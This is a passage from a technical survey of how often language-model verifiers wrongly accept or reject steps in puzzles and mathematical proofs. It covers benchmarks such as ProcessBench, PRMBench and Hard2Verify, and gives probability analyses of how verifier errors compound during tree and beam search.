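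| Domain | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | First attempt | GPT-4 checking | Program checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 10.4% (320 of 3,071) | 20.7% (213 of 1,029) | 5 | 3 | 36 |
| Graph colouring | 6.5% (25 of 382) | 95.8% (113 of 118) | 16 | 2 | 38 |
| Blocksworld | 18.6% (64 of 345) | 15.5% (24 of 155) | 40 | 55 | 60 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 0.5% (2 of 397) | 97.1% (100 of 103) | 4 | 0 | 10 |

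Checking its own work cut GPT-4's score in graph colouring from 16 to 2, because it rejected nearly every correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one. This problem is hard to see from its accuracy as a verifier, which was 72.4%, since rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%. Self-checking helped only in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected the smallest share of correct solutions.

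The two Blocksworld rows use the same logical problem with different names. In the disguised version, an action might be called "succumb" and require a condition called "pain". GPT-4 rejected 15.5% of the correct plans when the names were familiar and 97.1% when they were disguised. Its error rate depended heavily on the wording, so a rate measured on one version of a problem can be badly wrong for another.

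When GPT-4 checked Game of 24 expressions that did equal 24, it calculated the value as 24 for 81.6% of them but marked only 79.1% as correct. It therefore rejected a small number of expressions even though it had calculated their value correctly.

Stechly and colleagues also removed the critiques and asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, while the program picked out any correct answer. This solved 28, 40, 68 and 9 problems in the four domains, about as many as the version with feedback, so most of the gain came from having several attempts and a reliable checker. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the exact rates are out of date, but the experiment remains a clear case of false negatives making a system perform worse than its first guess.

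### Correct crosswords judged impossible

The crossword experiments in *Tree of Thoughts* show false negatives during a tree search. GPT-4 sometimes judged a clue impossible to fill on a correct board, and the search then abandoned that board. Crosswords of this size contain rare and obsolete words, and GPT-4 mistook "agend", an old form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

Yao and colleagues did not count how often this happened, so there is no error rate. They did rerun the search without pruning, on the same 20 puzzles and with the same limit of 100 steps.

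| | With pruning | Without pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles where the search reached the correct board | 7 | 4 |
| Puzzles where it returned the correct board | 4 | 1 |
| Correct words in the boards it returned | 60% | 41.5% |

The top two rows differ because the search returns the deepest board it reached, which is not always the best one. Pruning helped overall, even with a verifier that made mistakes, because it left more of the 100 steps for other branches. But with pruning, the search could not solve three of the four puzzles it had solved without pruning. With only 20 puzzles, the size of either effect is uncertain.

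*How Far are LLMs from Real Search?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the gains possible from better checking. It compares beam search in which a language model judges the states with the same search plus a rule-based verifier. Averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, adding the verifier raised the share of problems solved from 54% to 79% in the Game of 24 and from 45% to 90% in crosswords. In Blocksworld the share was 0% with or without the verifier, so something other than the lack of a rule-based check must have been limiting the search.

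### Models from 2025 and 2026

The best reasoning models of late 2025 made far fewer errors on puzzles than GPT-4o had. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of solvable and unsolvable puzzles and used programs to confirm which were solvable. The puzzles included the Game of 24, mazes, Hitori (shading cells in a grid so that no number repeats in a row or column) and Hamiltonian paths and cycles (routes that visit every point of a network exactly once).

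The models judged whole puzzles, not states partway through a search, and got credit on a solvable puzzle only for solving it. The share of solvable puzzles that a model failed to solve is therefore an upper limit on its false-negative rate, because it includes both the puzzles the model wrongly called unsolvable and any it failed to solve for other reasons. In the table, the first figure is the share of unsolvable puzzles that the model did not recognize as unsolvable, and the second is this upper limit.

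| Puzzle | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.1, low setting | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 22.5% / 2% | 50% / 86% | 6% / 6% |
| Hamiltonian cycle | 6% / 16.5% | 18% / 91.7% | 2% / 0% |
| Hamiltonian path | 4% / 16% | 14% / 50% | 10% / 0% |
| Hitori | 14% / 30% | 88% / 94% | 0% / 2% |
| Hard mazes | 2% / 2% | 6% / 14% | 9% / 4% |

Gemini 3 made each kind of error at most 10% of the time on every puzzle. GPT-5.1 did much worse, probably partly because of its low setting, though Peng and colleagues did not test a higher one. Small models still tended to judge unsolvable puzzles to be solvable. Qwen3-4B solved 81% of the solvable Game of 24 puzzles but recognized only 17% of the unsolvable ones.

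So GPT-4o's error rates no longer describe the best models, and Gemini 3's may already be too high as a guide, since stronger models have appeared after it. GPT-4o's rates could still describe a verifier used in practice, because a search may need thousands of verdicts, which is a reason to use a small model or a low setting. Careful checking on these puzzles is also somewhat circular, because the surest way to show that a state is viable is to find a solution, which completes the search.

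*LocusRL* (2026) tested ranking, which matters more to beam search, in a board game where pieces drop into columns. Language models scored the moves in each pair, and a program supplied the reference labels. Excluding pairs without two valid scores, a DeepSeek model ranked 65 of 73 pairs correctly (89%) and a GLM model 71 of 76 (93%). The DeepSeek model misranked 3 of 20 pairs that tested an immediate win. The labels are less certain than those from exhaustive search because they came from tactical rules such as "block a threat", one of which later needed correcting.

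### Viable states that lead nowhere

In the 8-puzzle, the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3×3 grid until they are in order. Any move can be undone, so a solvable puzzle has no dead ends. A verifier that labelled every state viable would therefore make no errors, but it would not help the search, which needs a judgement of which moves make progress.

In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, Schepanowski and Ling (2025) tested that judgement by giving four models a list of the valid moves at each turn and asking for the best one. No model solved any of the 50 puzzles within the 50-move limit. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92% of runs. GPT-5-mini mostly avoided this, but it made almost 47 moves on average and brought the tiles only about six steps closer to their places in total.

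The test was strict because a single repeated board ended a run and the models saw only their previous move. Search software can easily avoid repeats by keeping a list of visited boards. GPT-5-Thinking also did better when it could plan a whole solution at once, solving 30% of the puzzles with its best prompt. Still, the result shows that a model can fail badly at choosing between states even when none of them is a dead end.

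*PACE* (2026) contrasts sliding puzzles with Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a box pushed into a corner is stuck there. Sokoban is therefore better for testing whether a verifier can spot dead ends, and the 8-puzzle for testing whether it can recognize progress.

### Where exact labels run out

Even when a puzzle's rules are simple, working out whether a position is a dead end can take too much computation. A filled-in Sudoku grid is quick to check, but the shortest solution to a Sokoban puzzle can be exponentially long in the size of the puzzle. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) cites Culberson's proof that deciding whether a Sokoban puzzle is solvable is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Exact error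 rates therefore come mostly from small puzzles.

*TsuGO* (2026) tests language models on Go problems in which they must choose, from four options, the first move that saves or kills a group of stones. Five amateur players, helped by the Go program KataGo, spent about 60 hours reviewing the answers to 300 problems. Their review established which first moves were acceptable, but not the status of every position that could follow. Most of the models tested were well below perfect accuracy on the four-option version.

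Peng and colleagues also tested models on written mathematics by inserting contradictions into problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A language model and human reviewers, rather than an exact solver, confirmed that the altered problems were unsolvable. Gemini 3 solved 95% of the sound AIME problems but recognized only 21% of the contradictory ones, compared with at least 90% on every type of puzzle. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1 recognized 40% and 43%. Recognizing a contradictory problem is different from finding a wrong step in a solution, but the gap is a good reason not to assume that a verifier with low error rates on puzzles will also have low error rates on written mathematics.

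## Error rates on written mathematical reasoning

No program can label every state of a written solution as viable or dead, so error rates for mathematical prose depend mostly on human judgement. The usual benchmarks are ProcessBench (December 2024), PRMBench (January 2025) and Hard2Verify (October 2025). In all three, the verifier judges whether steps are correct, not whether a state can still lead to a solution.

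### The three benchmarks

ProcessBench contains 3,400 expert-labelled solutions, of which 2,221 are flawed and 1,179 are correct. GSM8K accounts for 400 of them, and MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH for 1,000 each. A verifier receives the whole solution and must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

In an example from Zheng and colleagues, the task is to find the n between 0 and 180 that satisfies cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses the identity cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. A verifier therefore gets credit only for identifying the third step as the error.

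PRMBench often appears alongside ProcessBench, but its errors were inserted by a model rather than found by people. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite most of them to contain a particular kind of error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the results and approved more than 92% of the edits. The benchmark has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps, with an average of about 13 steps per solution, two of them wrong. The verifier must judge every step. PRMScore is a weighted sum of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for wrong ones. Random guessing scores 50 and people score 83.8.

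Pisano and Navigli (2026) point out in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* that up to a quarter of PRM800K's final labels could be wrong, because annotators had to match more than 75% of a set of reference labels to qualify.

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder benchmark, with 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the problems ask for a proof, so a verifier can't rely on a memorised answer. Fifty-two annotators spent over 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps, with three rounds of review after the first grading. Grading one solution took 90 minutes on average.

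The strict grading counts a step as wrong if it cites a theorem without meeting its conditions or relies on an earlier wrong step. Errors therefore come in runs, and the 158 flawed solutions contain 780 wrong steps. A verifier that catches the first mistake can easily mark down the steps that depend on it, while one that misses it will probably miss several wrong steps. The percentages that Pandit and colleagues report imply only 42 fully correct solutions, so misjudging one lowers a verifier's accuracy on correct solutions by more than two percentage points.

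### ProcessBench from 2024 to 2026

The table below combines the first ProcessBench results with two from 2026. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small general model, with extended reasoning switched off and a prompt that told it to be critical. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) trained a generative PRM that also reads the steps after the one it is judging. Each cell gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which the verifier located the first error, then the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

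| Verifier | Year of test | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 2024 | 32.4 / 91.7 | 15.0 / 71.1 | 14.2 / 73.0 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 2024 | 61.8 / 82.9 | 17.9 / 31.9 | 14.0 / 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 2024 | 53.1 / 95.3 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 2024 | 72.5 / 96.9 | 31.0 / 94.1 | 28.2 / 90.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 70.0 / 91.2 | 45.8 / 58.4 | 45.2 / 65.6 |
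| o1-mini, prompted | 2024 | 88.9 / 97.9 | 80.2 / 95.6 | 74.8 / 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 2026 | 58.5 / 94.3 | 58.4 / 77.9 | 58.6 / 75.5 |
| GPRM, 14B | 2026 | 62.3 / 93.4 | 70.8 / 77.4 | 72.5 / 78.3 |

Verifiers with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. On OlympiadBench, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o have fairly similar F1 scores, 46.7 and 51.4. But Llama accepted nearly every correct solution and located under a third of the errors, while GPT-4o located almost half of the errors and failed to accept four in ten correct solutions. A search that pruned on GPT-4o's verdicts would discard far more correct work than one that pruned on Llama's.

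A verifier that notices a problem but blames the wrong step gets no credit in the first number in each cell. In the analysis behind GPRM, Zhang and colleagues found that a verifier without access to later steps located the first error in 49.2% of cases, blamed the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error altogether in 13.2%, so most of its failures came from blaming the wrong step. This also affects a search, because a verifier that blames a step before the error rejects a correct step, and one that blames a step after it has already let the error through.

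The clearest progress since 2024 is in small models on hard problems. GPRM averages an F1 of 75.8 across the four collections with 14 billion parameters, and 74.3 with 4 billion. The 72-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team released in early 2025 scores higher, at 78.3, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026). GPRM's ProcessBench comparison leaves that model out. Both PRMs score below o1-mini, a general reasoning model that scored 87.9 in 2024.

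Nikulkov also trained a verifier using only the correctness of final answers, without step labels. It scored 68.9 on GSM8K but 28.3 on Omni-MATH, and its overall average was 44.9. Its smaller size, 8 billion parameters, may explain part of the gap to the Qwen model.

Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini shared the best score in the original PRMBench tests, 68.8, and GPRM has since raised it to 74.6. One stage of GPRM's training included examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, which could give it an unfair advantage. The effect is probably small, because the 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 before that stage and 73.9 after it.

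### Hard2Verify

In Hard2Verify, the verifier judges every step, which gives false-positive and false-negative rates directly. The table lists these rates first, then the results of a separate ProcessBench-style test in which the verifier identifies the first error. All figures are percentages.

| Verifier | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected | First error located | Correct solutions accepted |
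|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.3 | 5.7 | 62.7 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.4 | 11.9 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 38.3 | 5.5 | 49.4 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.3 | 2.5 | 25.9 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.9 | 1.8 | 12.0 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.9 | 10.5 | 28.0 | 55.6 |

The last row is less certain than the others. Its solution-level percentages fit 18 correct and 82 flawed solutions, which suggests that the trained PRMs ran on only half of the set.

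GPT-5 was the best verifier overall, but it accepted about one in five wrong steps. It did better on whole solutions. When one rejected step was enough to fail a solution, GPT-5 failed 93.7% of the flawed solutions and 6 of the 42 correct ones. It often detected that a proof was faulty without identifying exactly where the fault began.

The prompt also affects a verifier's score. When Pandit and colleagues identified the first error from the model's step-by-step verdicts instead of asking for it directly, GPT-5's F1 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but the F1 of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A difference of a few points between two verifiers may therefore come from the prompt.

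GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, so these rates probably overstate how often the best verifiers of late 2026 err. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports a combined score of 82.1 for a trained verifier, well above GPT-5.5's score at a high reasoning setting. But that verifier judges whole proofs and accepts one only if all eight separate checks pass it, so its score can't be converted into an error rate for steps.

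Small open models were still weak verifiers in 2026. Zhou and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting located the first error in 19.0% of flawed Hard2Verify solutions and accepted 90.5% of correct ones. FARE-20B, a version of the same model fine-tuned on 2.5 million evaluation examples, located the first error more often (28.5%) but accepted fewer correct solutions (76.2%).

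### Leniency is the usual failure

Pandit and colleagues ranked 23 prompted models by how well they judged steps. Going down the ranking, the share of wrong steps caught fell towards zero and the share of correct steps accepted rose towards 100%, because the weakest models accepted nearly every step. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, and the researchers suggest that a verifier may need some of that ability to find any errors.

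The flawed steps that Seed-OSS-36B accepted include two with gaps in the argument. In one proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but established it for only a single input. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 split a problem into cases and left one out. Neither step contained an obvious miscalculation.

PRMBench shows the same tendency. ReasonEval-7B, a trained PRM, correctly classified 95.5% of correct steps and 21.2% of wrong ones. The bias was milder in general models. GPT-4o scored 82.9% on correct steps and 58.2% on wrong ones, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 89.0% and 49.8%.

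Verifiers can accept errors even in very easy steps. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which a solution to a problem about bandages simplifies (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. Qwen3-8B restated that 100 bandages were bought and 25 used, then accepted the step without redoing the arithmetic.

The same model also rejected a correct step. Another solution gave the area of a rectangle measuring 4 yards by 5 yards as 20 square yards. Qwen3-8B rejected this because the diagram did not make clear which side was the length and which was the width, although the area is the same either way. In both cases the written check looks like a justification for a verdict the model had already reached. The researchers could shift such verdicts by altering the model's internal activations, which makes this method a possible remedy.

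Some verifiers reject most correct solutions. In the 2024 tests, Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 0.8% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions, and the Skywork PRM in the table above accepted under a third of the correct OlympiadBench ones. Finding out which error dominates requires measuring both how often a verifier accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects correct ones, though leniency is a reasonable first guess for an untested verifier.

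### Who wrote the solution

A search often uses one model as both generator and verifier, so it matters whether models judge their own solutions too leniently. Zhou and colleagues report that earlier studies, including Lu and co-authors' *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), found that models are biased toward accepting flawed solutions written by themselves or by a related model.

The evidence in Hard2Verify is more mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, which looks like a preference for its own work. It also caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of wrong steps in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may be harder to detect. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing several verifiers on the same errors,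 and three models are not many for that.

Solutions by strong generators are harder to check. All three models found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which got only 4 of 72 solutions fully correct. As a verifier, Claude missed most of the errors made by the other two. This result counts against pairing a strong generator with a cheap verifier to save money.

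For each problem, Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps that a model wrote correctly with the share that it later classified accurately as correct or incorrect. The second share was nearly always higher, and they conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving. However, the second share can easily exceed the first. A model that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps it wrote correctly, so its two shares are equal, and the second becomes higher if the model rejects even slightly more incorrect steps than correct ones.

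Trained verifiers also seem to do worse on solutions from newer models. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter PRM averaged 78.3 on ProcessBench, where the solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier, but 37.3 on the matching Hard2Verify task. Llama-3.3-70B fell even further, from 58.0 to 2.5. Newer generators can't explain all of these drops, because Hard2Verify's problems are also harder, most require proofs, and the grading is stricter.

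A comparison within Hard2Verify avoids that difficulty. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model about a ninth of the size, beat the older PRM at judging steps, with an F1 of 53.5 against 35.5. It was slightly worse at identifying the first error, with 34.3 against 37.3, though the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 50.5. Zhou and colleagues cite other work where evaluators trained on the output of one generation of models did poorly on output from the next. ProcessBench can't detect this decline because its solutions never change, so a developer who picks a PRM by its ProcessBench score may get one that works badly with a current generator.

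### What else the scores respond to

Ideally, a score would depend only on whether the reasoning is valid. PRMBench tests this indirectly, because it groups errors by type. The table gives PRMScores for five of the nine types. The first column of scores shows the average for the 14 trained PRMs in the original tests.

| Fault in the step | Average PRM, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPRM 14B, 2026 | People |
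|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statement made with great confidence | 64.2 | 78.6 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| Plain false statement | 61.5 | 73.7 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
| Statement subtly altered to look right | 59.5 | 71.2 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
| Missing premise or condition | 54.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| Redundant step | 50.5 | 50.4 | 69.5 | 80.2 |

The verifiers scored slightly higher on confidently worded false statements than on plain ones. Missing premises were much harder to detect, which is consistent with the gaps that Seed-OSS overlooked. The 2025 PRMs could barely distinguish redundant steps from useful ones. Redundant steps contain no error, but they can use up a search's budget, as can the neutral steps in PRM800K.

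Another type consists of alternative solutions with no errors. The 14 PRMs averaged 95.3 on these, but a verifier that accepted everything would get full marks.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests the effect of surface features more directly. It compares the scores of solutions before and after edits that change their style but not their meaning. For both PRMs tested, one from Qwen and one from Skywork, the score changes clustered tightly around zero. The paper also tests edits that break the logic but keep the text fluent. The Qwen model failed to lower its score for a solution paired with the wrong question, though it partly detected invented reasoning. The Skywork model did the reverse.

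*Reward Under Attack* suggests that PRMs may mainly detect whether text sounds like reasoning. The results also fit a narrower explanation, that each PRM learned some logical checks and not others, depending on its training data. Under either explanation, a fluently written dead end has a fair chance of a high score. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of length, which would require padding a step without changing its content.

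A verifier's accuracy may also depend on where in the solution an error occurs. Song and colleagues found that PRMs such as Math-Shepherd caught more errors the later they occurred, while the proprietary general models were about equally accurate throughout. If so, these PRMs are worst at catching errors in the first steps, when a beam search's choices about which candidates to discard matter most. But the analysis covers only wrong steps, and a PRM that gave lower scores to all late steps, right or wrong, would produce the same pattern.

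### From benchmark to search

A verifier that scores perfectly on these benchmarks could still mislead a search, because a correct step can lead to a dead end and a flawed one can be repaired. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) criticize labels that stop at the first error, because they treat all later steps as invalid or leave them unlabelled, even if one of those steps repairs the mistake.

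Step-level scores also did not predict how well a PRM chooses among finished answers. Song and colleagues compared seven PRMs' PRMScores with their best-of-8 accuracy on MATH and OlympiadBench and found a rank correlation of −0.05 (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse). Math-Shepherd scored 47.0 on PRMBench, below random guessing, but picked a correct answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for a Qwen PRM that scored 65.5. All seven accuracies fell between 72.7% and 75.1%, so the best-of-8 order may be mostly noise.

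The benchmarks also give prompted models the whole solution, including later steps that often expose an earlier mistake. When Zhang and colleagues gave their verifier the later steps, it identified the wrong step as the error in 15.7% of cases, compared with 37.6% without them. During a search, those steps don't exist yet. To use GPRM there, the generator must first complete each candidate, which loses much of the computation that early pruning is meant to save.

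The steps in ProcessBench are also more uniform than those a verifier receives in a search that splits solutions at line breaks. Some generators broke lines after every fragment and others wrote dense paragraphs, so Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide the solutions into logically complete steps.

The benchmark solutions are ordinary samples, whereas a search keeps the candidates that its own verifier scored highest. The flawed candidates that remain are the ones this verifier wrongly scored high. Even an accurate false-positive rate of 20% on ordinary samples can therefore understate the share of bad states in the beam.

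## How errors compound during search: calculations and theorems

A search acts on many verdicts in a row, and each one affects which states the verifier judges next, so even a modest error rate per verdict can make the search fail. If errors are independent, simple probability gives the size of this effect. Real verifiers' errors are not independent, but the independent case shows which quantities matter.

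### Losing the route to a solution

Suppose that a problem has one route to a correct solution, and that a search prunes every state its verifier rejects. Let β be the false-negative rate and T the number of prunings along the route. The route survives only if the verifier accepts all T of its states:

chance of survival = (1 − β)^T

With β = 0.1 and T = 10, the correct route's chance of surviving, (1 − β)^T, is about 35%. For the route to survive ten prunings 90% of the time, β must be about 1%, and for thirty prunings, about 0.35%. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for searches that back up from dead ends, with T as the number of branch points on the solution path.

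Most problems have more than one route to a solution. If R routes have no states in common, the search loses all of them with probability [1 − (1 − β)^T]^R. Three routes raise the chance of success from 35% to about 72%, and seven raise it to 95%. Routes that share their early steps help less. If three routes share their first five states and differ in the last five, the chance of success is about 55%, because rejecting any shared state removes all three.

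These figures assume that the verifier errs independently at each state, that β is the same at every state, and that the generator always proposes the next state on the route. If the generator proposes it only with probability g, each factor in the formula becomes g × (1 − β).

### How a dead end grows

Every state below a dead end is also a dead end. Suppose that the search has accepted one, that the generator writes b continuations of each state, and that the verifier accepts each with probability α, its false-positive rate. An accepted state then leads to bα accepted states one level down on average, and the expected number k levels down is

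(bα)^k

With b = 5 and α = 0.1, the average number of states halves at each level, and the whole dead end adds about 2 states to the search, including the first. With α = 0.3, the average number grows by half at each level, and the total averages about 171 by depth 10. About a third of these dead ends die out before then, so the rest average more than 171.

The turning point is α = 1/b, which is 20% with five continuations. In the puzzle tests, o1 accepted 27% of Sudoku dead ends and GPT-4o accepted 94%, so both would be past it. Generating more continuations can also move a search past this point. With α = 0.15, a dead end adds about 4 states to the search if the generator writes five continuations and 171 if it writes ten.

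This calculation, too, assumes independent errors. It also assumes that α is the same at every level and that the search follows every accepted state, as a depth-first search does until its budget runs out.

Dead ends can use up much of a search's budget. In one experiment, Phua and colleagues gave small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models) logic puzzles with 50 true-or-false variables and a list of conditions to satisfy. In one set-up, the search turned back only when ordinary software found a contradiction. It never rejected a viable state, but it followed each dead end until the contradiction surfaced, and it solved only 32% of the puzzles within its budget. With a perfect detector of dead ends and the same model choosing the branches, it solved all of them. The detector helped less when a weaker model chose the branches, raising success from 17% to 46%, with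 large differences between training runs.

### Why the highest score is often a flattering error

Beam search ranks states instead of accepting or rejecting each one, so it needs a different calculation. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, model a PRM's score as

score = true value + bias + noise

The bias is a fixed, bounded error for each state. The noise is an independent draw from a normal distribution for each candidate. A search that takes the highest-scoring candidate tends to pick one whose error inflates its score.

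Suppose that 2 of 16 candidates are viable and that, before noise is added, both score two standard deviations of the noise above every dead end. The verifier ranks a given viable state above a given dead end 92% of the time. But the search compares the higher-scoring of the two viable states with the highest-scoring of 14 dead ends. The largest error among the 14 dead ends averages +1.7 standard deviations, and the larger error of the two viable states averages +0.6, so the average lead shrinks from 2 to about 0.9. A dead end ranks first about 19% of the time. With 62 dead ends, their largest error averages about +2.3, and a dead end ranks first about 40% of the time.

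The table gives these chances for a search that keeps one state and for one that keeps four.

| Candidates | Top state is a dead end | Top four are all dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| 2 viable, 14 dead ends | 19% | 1.5% |
| 2 viable, 62 dead ends | 40% | 12% |
| 8 viable, 56 dead ends | 7% | less than 0.1% |

Joo and Klabjan's first theorem covers candidates with unequal leads. Let v be the number of viable states, d the number of dead ends, and G the largest lead that any viable state has over any dead end, bias included, in standard deviations of the noise. Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. Then, for any number λ,

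chance that a dead end ranks first ≥ Φ(λ)^v × [1 − Φ(G + λ)^d]

The first factor is the chance that no viable state gets an error above λ. The second is the chance that at least one dead end gets an error above G + λ, which is enough to overcome the lead. When both happen, a dead end wins. It can also win in other ways, so the theorem gives only a lower bound on the failure rate. With the best choice of λ, the bounds for the first two rows of the table are about 7% and 20%, while the exact failure rates are 19% and 40%.

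For a beam that keeps w states, at least w dead ends must overcome the lead, and the bound becomes

Φ(λ)^v × (chance that at least w of the d dead ends have errors above G + λ)

Keeping four states helps so much in the table because the search then loses every viable state only if four dead ends happen to outscore all the viable ones at the same step.

### When more candidates help

The number of viable candidates depends on the generator. Joo and Klabjan's second theorem assumes that the generator writes N candidates independently and that each is viable with probability p. For a search that keeps one state, the chance of losing the route at one step is at least

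(1 − p)^N + Σ (chance of exactly k viable candidates) × (first theorem's bound for k viable states and N − k dead ends)

with the sum running from k = 1 to N. The first term covers the cases where the generator writes no viable candidate, so that even a perfect verifier would fail.

With p = 1/8, N = 16 and the same lead of two standard deviations, the chance of failure, computed exactly, is about 31%. The generator writes no viable candidate in 12% of cases, and the verifier picks a dead end over a viable candidate in another 19%. With 64 candidates, the chance of failure falls to about 9%.

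Joo and Klabjan warn that more candidates may not help, because they give the verifier more dead ends to overrate. The second row of the table shows how that can happen, but in that row all 48 extra candidates are dead ends. When the generator samples independently, the number of viable candidates grows too. If the noise is normal and all viable states have the same lead, a larger N always makes the top candidate more likely to be viable, because a higher winning score is then stronger evidence of a real lead.

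Adding more candidates does harm only if something else goes wrong. The verifier may favor some kind of dead end that a larger sample is more likely to include. Or its errors may have heavier tails than the normal distribution, so that it occasionally makes a huge mistake. If the tails are heavy enough, errors alone determine which of very many candidates scores highest, and that candidate is viable no more often than one picked at random.

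### From one step to a whole solution

A search that keeps one state must avoid failure at every step. If δ₁, δ₂ and so on are the theorem's minimum failure rates at each step, Joo and Klabjan show that the chance of staying on a viable route to depth T is at most the average, over possible search histories, of

(1 − δ₁) × (1 − δ₂) × … × (1 − δ_T)

In the example with p = 1/8, ten steps succeed about 2% of the time with 16 candidates per step and about 41% of the time with 64. According to the abstract, dead ends become more likely to get inflated scores as reasoning gets deeper, but this result shows only that risk accumulates. The paper assumes that noise and bias stay level or shrink with depth, so the verifier's judgement does not get worse at later steps. Errors also build up when a method samples steps using a verifier's scores, a problem that *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025)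 addresses with backtracking.

The 41% chance of success is far better than plain sampling would achieve here. Without search, only about one attempt in a billion (8^10) would take ten viable steps in a row. If p were 0.9, a single attempt would succeed 35% of the time and 16 attempts would almost always include a correct solution, so search would add little. The case for step-by-step scoring is therefore strongest when viable steps are rare and mistakes are hard to undo.

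*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares best-of-N with beam search. Other researchers' earlier guarantees for best-of-N contain a factor that can grow exponentially with the length of the solution. He and colleagues analyse a modified beam search that first discards improbable candidates, and the search error in their guarantee grows only polynomially with length.

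They also prove that ordinary beam search can need many samples. Their version has no step verifier and uses a reward model only on finished answers. It ranks states by their probability under the generator, which it estimates from N sampled tokens per state. They construct a problem where the correct next token has probability 1/C at every step, and show that if N is at most C²/16, the search loses the correct answer at least half the time. For C = 50, the correct token has a 2% chance at each step, and even 156 samples per state are too few to avoid this. The search overestimates the probability of the rare wrong tokens it happens to sample, and together these push the correct one out of the beam.

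This construction is extreme because it requires C to be much smaller than the fourth root of the vocabulary size. With C = 50, the vocabulary must be far larger than 6 million tokens, but real models have at most a few hundred thousand. The result applies more easily to whole reasoning steps, which can take far more forms than single tokens.

More sampling reduces noise, but it cannot correct scores that are systematically higher for the wrong state. The main guarantee from He and colleagues assumes that the correct partial solution is more probable than every rival at every depth. They also construct a problem where this assumption fails and a beam search that keeps only one state loses the correct answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it takes.

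### When asking again gives the same answer

*Searching a Tree with Permanently Noisy Advice* (Boczkowski, Korman and Rodeh, 2016) studies errors that repeated ratings cannot remove. A searcher starts at the root of a tree and looks for a treasure at one of its nodes. Every node except the treasure's has a pointer to one of its neighbours. With probability q, a node is faulty and its pointer leads to a neighbour chosen at random. Otherwise, the pointer leads one step closer to the treasure. Faults are independent between nodes, but rereading a node's pointer always gives the same result.

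Let Δ be the largest number of neighbours that any node has. When Δ is large, the turning point is about

q = 1/√Δ

With 100 neighbours per node, the turning point is about 10%. Below it, an algorithm that weighs all the pointers it has seen can find a treasure at depth d in a number of moves proportional to d√Δ, where Δ is the number of neighbours per node. Above it, in a tree that branches fully at every level, the average number of steps grows exponentially with depth for every algorithm, even one that can read all the pointers in advance.

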